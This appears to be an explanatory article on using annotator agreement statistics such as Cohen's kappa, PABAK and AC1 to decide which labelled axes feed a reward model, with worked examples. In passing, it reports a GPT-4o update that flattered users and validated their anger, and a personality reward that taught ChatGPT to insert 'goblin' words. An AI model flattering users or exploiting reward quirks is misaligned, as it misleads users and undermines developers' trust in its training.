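# Annotator agreement as a test for reward signals: kappa thresholds, fine-grained labels and audits by language models

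## How human labels become a reward, and the argument for testing them first

Annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators, the people who label data, give the same labels to the same items when working independently. It matters because AI models are trained partly on human judgements of their responses. An annotator may record whether a response is correct, whether it is coherent, or whether it is better than another response. Each of these qualities is called an axis. Developers convert the labels on one or more axes into a reward, the number a model is trained to increase.

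Annotators often disagree, and they disagree more about some axes than others. A developer can therefore adopt an agreement gate, a rule that includes an axis in the reward only if annotators agree on it well enough. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

### From a label to a reward

Human labels matter most for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a short story or giving advice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts automatic checks, which give reliable rewards but need checkable outcomes, with rewards learned from preferences, which apply broadly but require human labels and can be opaque.

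Suppose a user asks a language model why beans take longer to cook in the mountains. Response A explains that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and cooks the beans more slowly. Response B is longer and friendlier, and attributes the delay to the cold mountain air. An annotator reads both and prefers A.

Developers collect thousands of such choices and train a reward model on them. This is usually a language model adapted to read a prompt and a response and put out a single number. The standard link between that number and the annotator's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe as the backbone of many mainstream reward models. It turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted probability:

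P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, it predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Training shifts the scores to make the recorded choice more probable, so a vote for A widens the gap and a vote for B narrows it. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the gap would settle at about 1. If they split evenly, it would settle at zero, and this pair would not train the reward model to score either response higher.

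In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the annotators never judged the responses that the reward model scored during that stage. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limited how much training could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

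A commercial model may be trained on several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the company's considerations when choosing reward signals, and explains that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, so adding a signal means giving it a nonzero weight.

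### Three forms of label

The choice of A over B is a pairwise preference. Annotators could instead have rated each response on several axes, or checked it against rubric criteria, a written list of requirements for a good answer. For the question about beans, the labels might look like this:

| Form of label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | A is better than B |
| Rating on several axes, 1 to 5 | A: correctness 5, coherence 4, verbosity 2. B: correctness 1, coherence 4, verbosity 4 |
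| Rubric criteria, for A | Says that water boils at a lower temperature (weight 3): yes. Names lower air pressure as the cause (weight 2): yes. Suggests a remedy such as a pressure cooker (weight 1): no |

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly train on preferences between responses and keep ratings as supplementary information. Annotators often mark how much better one response is, but much of that detail is lost before training. Liu and colleagues report that Meta collected preferences at four strengths for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

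Ratings record each quality of a response separately. In its guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), for instance, NVIDIA asked annotators to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-point scale. A reward model can learn to predict each score, and the developer can decide afterwards how much weight to give each.

With a rubric, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a weighted sum, with an adjustment for criteria that the judge scores in reverse. Without reverse-scored criteria, the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns, which for response A is (3 + 2) / 6, or 0.83. The weights reflect how important the criteria are. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into Essential, Important and Optional, plus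 a Pitfall category for common mistakes. People can write the criteria and also apply them to a sample of responses to train or check the judge.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) favours rubrics because a single score hides distinctions that separate criteria preserve. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found less support for rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, where 51 practising lawyers judged model-written legal work that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Rankings from pairwise preferences matched the intended order closely (mean rank correlation 0.908), while rankings from rubric scores barely matched it (0.150). But the better work was also longer. When the researchers reversed which response was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the above-chance preference for better work was associated with length.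 Lawyers could therefore agree closely because they share a preference for longer work.

### Reliability and validity

Labels can therefore lack reliability or validity, a distinction that *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) borrows from the social sciences. Labels are reliable if a second round of labelling would reproduce them, and valid if they record the quality that the developer meant.

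*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of labels that are consistent but not valid. An annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading every time. The annotator will give the same responses the same scores next month, and a colleague with the same reading will agree. But if the developer wanted to know whether responses were emotionally supportive, all of these labels measure the wrong quality, and repeating them will not reveal the problem.

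The same thing can happen to whole panels. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared three experts and five crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with those of the other four. The experts were mostly more consistent, though they had seen one another's scores before the final round. Yet the two panels' average ratings correlated at no more than 0.07 on any of four axes. Each panel would look sound to anyone who checked only its internal consistency, but the two can hardly have been measuring the same quality. Narayanan does not claim to know which panel was right.

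### The argument for an agreement gate

The case for a gate comes down to four premises:

1. A reward teaches whatever its labels record.
2. Labels that annotators cannot reproduce record little about the response.
3. Kappa shows whether annotators can reproduce them.
4. Below some value of kappa, training on an axis does more harm than leaving it out.

If all four hold, a developer should measure kappa on every axis before training and drop those that fall short.

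OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows why premise 1 is appealing. OpenAI had built a reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, that reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this, but the model learned to use these words, even in conversations where the user had not chosen the personality. Premise 1 could fail because a reward model may learn something that the annotators never meant to record. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format.

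An example from Ghafouri and colleagues supports premise 2. In an existing dataset, they found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The response was identical each time, so it can't explain the different scores. Premise 2 could still fail, because labels that vary widely one by one may be right on average. Liu and colleagues cite an example from Francis Galton, in which the mean of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was off by one pound.

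Premise 3 reflects a real weakness of raw agreement. Two annotators who each pass 90% of responses at random will still match on 82% of them, and kappa corrects for these chance matches. The premise could fail because kappa can be 0 even when annotators agree almost completely. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs, the other accepted 199, and kappa was 0.

Premise 4 matters most in practice, and developers already act on something like it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much" better, but only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, and the researchers then tested models on the "much better" labels alone. Other teams filter single comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discarded any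 comparison on which even the three closest annotations were more than two points apart. Neither practice shows that the discarded labels would have harmed training, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Premise 4 could be false, because a reward can work even when agreement is quite modest. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and evaluators still preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

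The argument is for testing each axis separately, because a single figure for a whole dataset can hide large differences between axes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and adherence to scope. Pooled across all the axes, it was 0.54. A test based only on the pooled figure would have accepted or rejected all four axes together.

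### Why test before training

A fault in a reward that is found late can reach users and later models. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in November 2025, after it had launched GPT-5.1, and traced them to the personality reward only after GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it developed the same behavior. The company's sycophancy problem surfaced faster but more publicly. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had looked good in standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, but after release it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

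An agreement test might well have missed both faults. Clicks on a chatbot's answers normally come from one user per answer, so there is no second label to compare, and a reward can favour goblins with perfect consistency. But the two cases do show how hard it is to learn about a reward from the behaviour of a finished model, because the effects of several changes have mixed and someone has to work backwards to the cause.

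Labelling a sample twice costs little compared with a contract for preference data. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a response against a rubric. At that pace, two of them could score the same 300 responses in about 47 hours of combined work, or roughly $5,900 at the $125 an hour that the researchers assigned to lawyers from a data company. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000. Deliveries typically run for six weeks, and the first weeks go to calibration, when the buyer has to throw away more of the labels. A developer could run the test during those first weeks, while it can still change the instructions to annotators.

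*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a test in which two people independently labelled 120 AI agent episodes on three axes. On one axis they agreed only 65% of the time, so they held a single meeting, revised the guidelines and labelled that axis again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, while kappa was 0.306.

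## What Cohen's kappa measures

In the test on AI agent episodes, raw agreement was 74.2% but kappa was 0.306, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, the share of items on which the two annotators would have matched if each had labelled at random with their own label frequencies. The two figures imply that chance agreement was about 63%, so the annotators exceeded chance by about 11 percentage points out of a possible 37.

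Kappa is that fraction:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement that annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

### A worked example

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 responses and mark each one as correct or incorrect.

| | Ben: correct | Ben: incorrect | Total |
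|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana: incorrect | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

1. They match on 45 + 35 = 80 responses, so Po = 0.80.
2. Ana marks 60% of responses as correct and Ben marks 50%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would mark 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% as correct and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% as incorrect, so Pe = 0.50.
3. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

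Kappa is negative when annotators match less often than expected by chance. In this example, Ana marked ten more responses as correct than Ben did, so they had to disagree on at least ten, and the maximum possible kappa was (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. *KappaAcc* (Bakeman, 2022) describes a program that reports this maximum next to kappa. A low maximum suggests that the annotators apply different standards, which clearer instructions might fix. A kappa far below its maximum means they also disagree about which responses deserve the label.

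### Why Cohen corrected for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. It rises only with agreement, unlike the chi-square statistic, which some researchers had used until then in place of raw agreement. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) explains that chi-square measures association, and that any departure from chance increases it. If Ben had given every response the opposite label to Ana's, chi-square would be as high as if they had agreed on everything.

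Raw agreement favours schemes with few labels. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels will match half the time, but only a third of the time with three equally likely labels. Raw agreement on a yes-or-no axis is therefore not directly comparable with raw agreement on a five-point axis, because the agreement expected by chance differs.

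Chance correction can also expose annotators who don't read the items, and those paid by the item have an obvious reason not to. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an invented example in which observers A and B each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and agree on 80. Observer C answers "no" every time and also agrees with A on 80. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B, but 0 for A and C.

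### From kappa to an error rate

Kappa compares annotators with each other, but a developer mostly wants to know how often the labels are wrong. Estimating this error rate from kappa requires some assumptions. Suppose that half of the responses are correct, that Ana and Ben each mislabel a response with probability e whichever label is true, and that their errors are independent.

They match when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, which has probability e². So:

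Po = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Errors in the two directions cancel out, so each annotator marks half of the responses as correct and Pe = 0.5. Therefore:

κ = (1 − 2e + 2e² − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

Turning this round gives the error rate, e = (1 − √κ) / 2.

| Kappa | Raw agreement | Errors per annotator | Matching labels that are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 5% | 0.3% |
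| 0.6 | 80% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 13% |

Under these assumptions, each annotator is right 89% of the time at a kappa of 0.6, which is easy to misread as 60% accuracy. Kappa is lower than accuracy because it compares one imperfect set of labels with another. Even at a kappa of 0.2, each annotator is right on 72% of responses. The last column shows how a developer could benefit from keeping only the responses on which two annotators match. At a kappa of 0.6, this would cut the share of wrong labels from 11% to under 2% but discard a fifth of the data.

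The conversion between kappa and error rate depends on the number of labels. For K equally common labels, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same reasoning gives κ = (1 − eK / (K − 1))². In Bakeman's example, two observers sorted 120 events into five categories and reached a kappa of 0.61. Simulated observers needed to be 82% accurate to produce that kappa, which is an error rate of 18%. On a balanced yes-or-no label, the same kappa would imply an error rate of 11%.

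Bakeman concludes that investigators should ask whether observers are accurate enough rather than whether kappa is big enough, and suggests 85% or 90% accuracy as a reasonable goal. An accuracy goal would suit an agreement gate, since a developer can reason about a tolerable error rate more easily than about a tolerable kappa. But the estimated accuracy adds no new evidence, because it comes from the same table of matches and mismatches as kappa, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions used to estimate it.

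### When the assumptions fail

The same annotators get a lower kappa when one label is rare. If each mislabels 10% of responses, kappa is 0.64 on a balanced label. It falls to 0.39, by Bland's more general formula, when only one response in ten is truly a "yes". Looking up 0.39 in the table above would give an error rate of 19%, nearly twice the true value.

A single kappa doesn't determine each annotator's error rate. If Ana and Ben have different error rates, the derivation gives κ = (1 − 2e_Ana)(1 − 2e_Ben). A kappa of 0.6 could then mean that both mislabel about 11% of responses, or that Ana mislabels 20% and Ben none. A third annotator's labels can distinguish these cases. If Cleo labels the same responses, kappa might be 0.6 for Ana and Ben, 0.6 for Ben and Cleo, and 0.36 for Ana and Cleo. Multiplying Ben's two kappas and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e_Ben)² = 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.36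 = 1, so Ben makes no errors and the other two mislabel 20% each.

Shared errors weaken the argument for a gate most, because they make labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose Ana and Ben each mislabel 20 of 100 responses, and both are wrong on the same ten. They then disagree on only 20 responses. If the errors fall evenly on both labels, kappa is 0.6, which corresponds to an error rate of 11% in the table, although the true rate is 20%. If they shared all 20 errors, kappa would be 1. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong about what happened.

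Annotators can make related errors even without a common prejudice, because some items are harder than others. Banerjee and colleagues describe doctors who look for signs of lung disease on chest X-rays. Every doctor is more likely to misclassify a borderline case than an extreme one, so their errors cluster on the same X-rays. Suppose that half of the responses are clear and nobody mislabels them, while each annotator mislabels 40% of the rest. The average error rate is 20% and kappa is 0.52, which corresponds to an error rate of only 14% in the table.

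This is probably the usual case. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* that people who rate the same cases tend to make correlated judgements, though the earlier simulation studies of agreement statistics they reviewed all treated raters as independent. On a balanced axis, the error rates in the table are therefore better read as minimums than as estimates.

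### Ordered scales and weighted kappa

Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike. On a five-point scale for coherence, a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. The analyst sets a penalty for each kind of mismatch, usually from 0 for a match to 1 for the largest possible gap, and then computes:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

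Weighted kappa equals plain kappa if every mismatch has a penalty of 1. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the coherence of 100 responses as low, medium or high.

| | Ben: low | Ben: medium | Ben: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: low | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Ana: medium | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Ana: high | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 60 responses and differ by one step on the other 40. By chance, they would have matched on 34, differed by one step on 48 and differed by two steps on 18. Kappa now depends on the penalties:

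| Penalties | One step | Two steps | Observed penalty | Penalty expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic | 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| One step counts as a match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Quadratic penalties grow with the square of the distance between two ratings. Moving from plain to quadratic penalties cuts the observed penalty to a quarter, because all the observed mismatches are small. It cuts the expected penalty only to about half, because chance would also have produced large mismatches, which keep their full penalty. Annotators who understand a scale mostly disagree by one step, so quadratically weighted kappa is usually higher than plain kappa on the same ratings.

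Weighted kappa can also be lower than plain kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben gave each label as often as before but disagreed on only 20 responses, with one choosing "low" and the other "high" each time. Plain kappa would be 0.70 and quadratic kappa only 0.33. The quadratic figure is the better warning here, because annotators who choose opposite ends of a scale probably disagree about what the scale means.

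The right penalties depend on how the reward will be used. Banerjee and colleagues note that kappa with quadratic weights can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It therefore suits a reward model that learns to predict the numerical score. If the developer plans to reward only responses rated "high", a medium against a high is a complete disagreement, but quadratic weights would count it as a small one. Banerjee and colleagues also say that researchers set the weights before collecting the data. A developer who chose them afterwards could calculate all four figures for Ana and Ben and report the one that passes.

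### More than two annotators

Large labelling projects seldom have the same two people label everything. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, extends the calculation to any fixed number of labels per item. For each item, it computes the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. Bland reports a study in which ten psychotherapy analysts watched recorded discussions between people with anorexia and their families. They classified 40 statements as made in the role of an adult, a parent or a child. On one statement the analysts split four, four and two, so 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 of the 45 pairs matched, or 0.29. The average of this share over all statements is the observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa for the study was 0.43.

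Fleiss calculated chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies of all annotators. As Artstein and Poesio explain, this makes his statistic an extension of Scott's pi (1955), and his use of the name "kappa" has caused confusion ever since.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when some annotators are more lenient than others. Suppose Ana marks 70 of 100 responses as correct, Ben marks 30, and they match on 60. Cohen's method gives a chance agreement of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and a kappa of 0.31. Scott's method pools their labels, half of which are "correct", so chance agreement is 0.5 and pi is 0.20. Kappa is higher because it treats part of the disagreement as expected from two people with such different standards. Artstein and Poesio advise choosing between the methods by asking whether "chance" should refer to these particular annotators or to any annotators. In a large project,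 a response goes to whoever is available, so the pooled version usually fits better.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it accepts any number of annotators, any measure of distance between labels, and items that some annotators skipped. Allowing skipped items is useful when annotators join or leave partway through a project. Alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it pools label frequencies across annotators and corrects for small samples.

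When two annotators assign unordered labels to every item, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly equal to Scott's pi, according to the formulas in Artstein and Poesio's survey. For the lenient Ana and strict Ben, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, incorrectly states that alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa under these conditions.

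A developer therefore can't hold every coefficient to the same threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes kappa values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Ana and Ben's coherence ratings would fail that test with plain kappa and pass with quadratic weights. Small differences between methods can also decide the result. In the first example, Cohen's kappa is exactly 0.600 and Scott's pi is 0.596. Artstein and Poesio report that other researchers found the same problem at a threshold of 0.67, with Cohen's kappa on one side and the pooled version on the other. For a threshold to be usable, a developer has to specify the coefficient and the weights along with the number.

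### How much a sample can show

A kappa from 100 responses is an estimate, and another 100 responses would give a different one. Its approximate standard error, which measures how much kappa would vary from sample to sample, is:

SE = √(Po(1 − Po)) / ((1 − Pe)√n)

where n is the number of items. For Ana and Ben's first set of labels, Po is 0.8, Pe is 0.5 and n is 100, so the standard error is 0.4 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.08. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.44 to 0.76. With the conversion table's assumptions, that covers error rates from about 7% to 17%. With 1,000 responses, the interval would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65, or error rates of about 10% to 13%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items.

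Cohen published this formula in 1960, and it is slightly wrong. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) showed that its derivation combined contradictory assumptions and that it usually overstates the uncertainty. In their example of 200 cases, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. For Ana and Ben, it lowers it only from 0.080 to 0.078. The simple formula is good enough for planning a test, but a developer whose kappa on an axis is close to the threshold should use the corrected one.

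Many axes will be close to the threshold. If a balanced axis has a true kappa of 0.65 and the threshold is 0.6, a test on 100 responses will reject it about one time in four. The two people who relabelled the AI agent episodes had 120 items, so the 95% interval around their kappa of 0.306 is roughly 0.10 to 0.52. That range covers both very little agreement and a moderate amount.

A kappa significantly above zero shows only that annotators were not labelling at random. The psychotherapy analysts' kappa of 0.43 passed that test by more than 19 standard errors. Banerjee and colleagues consider the test of little interest for trained raters and recommend looking at a lower bound on kappa instead. A developer could require the bottom of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.6. On a balanced yes-or-no axis, annotators would then need a measured kappa of about 0.74 on 100 responses, or 0.65 on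 1,000. This stricter rule makes an axis less likely to pass by luck, but it will reject more good axes unless the developer pays for more double labelling. Labelling 300 responses twice would leave kappa uncertain by 0.09 either way. Labelling 1,000 twice would cost nearly $20,000 at the pace and pay of the lawyers who scored legal work.

Ordered scales need even larger samples. Banerjee and colleagues say that a confidence interval for weighted kappa is trustworthy only if the number of items is at least 16 times the square of the number of categories. A five-point scale would therefore need 400 items, which they call far too many for most studies.

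These intervals also treat every item as independent evidence. Banerjee and colleagues warn against this in studies where doctors examine both eyes of each patient, because the two eyes tend to be alike and counting them as unrelated cases can make the interval much too narrow. Responses to the same prompt can also be alike. If Ana and Ben labelled four responses to each of 25 prompts, they probably learned less about their agreement than they would have from 100 different prompts, and the true uncertainty is larger than 0.08. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of annotators. It describes how Ana and Ben would agree on more responses of the same kind, and a different pair could have a different kappa even on the same responses.

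## Why rare labels give a low kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben each mislabel 5% of responses, independently of each other. If the label applies to half of the responses, their kappa is 0.81. If it applies to only one in twenty, their kappa is about 0.45, although their error rate is the same and they still agree on 90.5% of responses. A threshold of 0.6 would accept the common label and reject the rare one.

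The difference comes from prevalence, which is how common a label is among the items.

### Adding prevalence to the error model

Let p be the share of responses that truly carry the label. As before, each annotator mislabels a response with probability e, whether or not it carries the label, and their errors are independent.

1. An annotator marks the label correctly on p(1 − e) of all responses and wrongly on (1 − p)e. The total share that each annotator marks is q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.
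2. Raw agreement is still Po = (1 − e)² + e², because prevalence has no effect on it.
3. By chance, both would mark a response with probability q² and both would leave it unmarked with probability (1 − q)². So Pe = q² + (1 − q)².
4. Putting Po and Pe into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives:

κ = (1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

When p is 0.5, q is also 0.5 and the formula reduces to the earlier (1 − 2e)². When p and e are both 0.05, q is 0.095 and kappa is 0.81 × 0.0475 / 0.0860 = 0.45. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives a more general version of the formula that allows the two annotators different error rates.

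| Responses that truly carry the label | Raw agreement | Kappa | One annotator's marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 28% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

The last column shows what happens to the labels. If 5 of 100 responses carry the label, Ana finds nearly all of them, but she also wrongly marks 5% of the other 95, which is nearly five more, so half of her marks are wrong. A low kappa on a rare label can therefore be a sign that many of the marks are wrong, even when the annotators are careful. Similarly, *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) concludes that kappa can, in some circumstances, indicate how much random mislabelling has weakened the associations measured in an epidemiological study.

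A fixed kappa threshold requires far more accuracy on a rare label. To reach a kappa of 0.6, each annotator can mislabel 11% of responses if half of them have the label, but only about 1.3% if 2% do. Mild imbalance has much less effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends an alternative to kappa once one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases, but at 60% Ana and Ben's kappa would still be 0.80.

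### High agreement with a low kappa

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. The better known, often called the kappa paradox, is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. The other is that annotators who use a label at different rates can get a higher kappa than annotators who use it equally often. The lenient Ana and strict Ben, who matched on 60 of 100 responses, had a kappa of 0.31. If both had passed 70 responses and still matched on 60, their kappa would have been 0.05.

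Even when kappa is low, it can distinguish pairs of annotators with nearly the same raw agreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether answers to mental-health questions suggested a medical resource, such as a lab test or a specialist referral. The models nearly always said no. Llama and Qwen matched on 96.22% of answers and had a kappa of 0.000, while OLMo and Qwen matched on 96.24% and had a kappa of 0.375, because only the second pair tended to say yes to the same answers.

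*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap among human experts. The study examined whether AI agents test their hypotheses and use the evidence they gather. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of the agents' work, labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, then labelled the links between steps. Three experts independently judged whether each of its labels was correct in 25 of the 626 records.

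Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, but their overall kappa was 0.067. The researchers attributed the low kappa to how common the verdict "correct" was. They preferred PABAK, a corrected coefficient, which averaged 0.853. The main text reports raw agreement and PABAK, and the kappa appears only in an appendix.

Prevalence only partly explains the low kappa. The experts also hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. The published percentages imply that, in 2,492 comparisons between two experts, both rejected the same label about 11 times and only one rejected it about 184 times. One expert rejected roughly 10% of the labels and another 0.5%. The experts' verdicts support the claim that most of the model's labels were right, but because they rarely rejected the same labels, their high agreement is weak evidence that they could recognise a mistake.

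A similar review shows that rare labels don't always produce a low kappa. For *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two people independently checked a model's annotations of 400 decisions from AI training experiments. They answered three questions about each decision, and the final acceptance rates were between 97.5% and 99.5%. Rejections were even rarer than in the study of AI scientists, yet kappa was between 0.80 and 0.87. When judging whether the quality ratings were justified, the reviewers both rejected ten records and disagreed on only three others.

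But kappas for such rare labels depend on very few cases. The 0.80 came from two shared rejections and one disagreement. If one reviewer had accepted either of the records they both rejected, kappa would have been 0.50. The kappa of 0 in *PairPref* depended on a single rejection, so it is very weak evidence of whether the two annotators would agree about bad pairs.

### Two proposed corrections

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed it in 1993, and *Kappa Variations*, a set of online notes, summarises their work. For two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 0.5, however often annotators use each label:

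PABAK = (Po − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2Po − 1

The best argument for PABAK is that, under the error model, it equals (1 − 2e)² at every prevalence if annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of response. Ana and Ben would score 0.81 in every row of the table above, and a developer could convert that score back into their 5% error rate. PABAK would then be a fair way to compare how careful annotators are on different axes.

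However, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't show whether annotators agree on the rare label. It can also change which axes look reliable. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (2014) compared a cloud-based system's reminders about patient care with local ones. For overdue blood pressure checks, kappa was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.33. For one rarer reminder about heart disease, kappa was 0.10 and PABAK was 0.85. Switching a gate from kappa to PABAK would therefore reverse the ranking of these two reminders.

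Gwet's alternative, AC1, starts from a different idea of chance. Gwet argues that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that kappa wrongly treats every label as a possible guess. AC1 estimates the amount of guessing from the label frequencies. If annotators often tossed a coin, their labels would be close to evenly split, so a very uneven split suggests that they seldom guessed. With two labels, and m as the average share of responses that annotators mark, the formula is:

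AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = 2m(1 − m)

As a label becomes rare, AC1's estimate of chance agreement approaches 0, while kappa's approaches 1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) therefore warns that the two coefficients are not comparable.

Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters with one category at 95% prevalence. Kappa underestimated their true reliability by 32% to 60%, and AC1 by about 2% at most. But the simulated raters either knew the right answer or chose at random between the two labels. Annotators who are unsure whether a response is dangerous, or who aren't reading, may mark it as safe by default. Their labels then fall mostly in one category even though they know little, and AC1 assumes that annotators with such uneven labels are not guessing.

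An example from Gwet's paper shows the disagreement between the two sides most clearly. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories. Both choose the common category for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet expects reliability to be high here and considers kappa's value hard to justify. But whenever one rater chooses the rare category, the other does not. If the ratings are meant to find the rare cases, a coefficient near zero is more useful.

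### A safety axis with 2% violations

Suppose a developer wants a reward to penalise dangerous medical advice, and 20 of 1,000 responses contain it. Ana and Ben read carefully, but each mislabels 5% of the responses, finding 19 of the 20 violations and also flagging 49 safe responses. Their flags overlap on 20 responses, 18 of which are real violations. Cleo and Dan only skim. Each finds no violations and flags five safe responses, with no overlap between them.

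| | Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that each annotator finds | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Responses that each annotator flags | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Raw agreement | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Agreement on "violation" | 29% | 0% |

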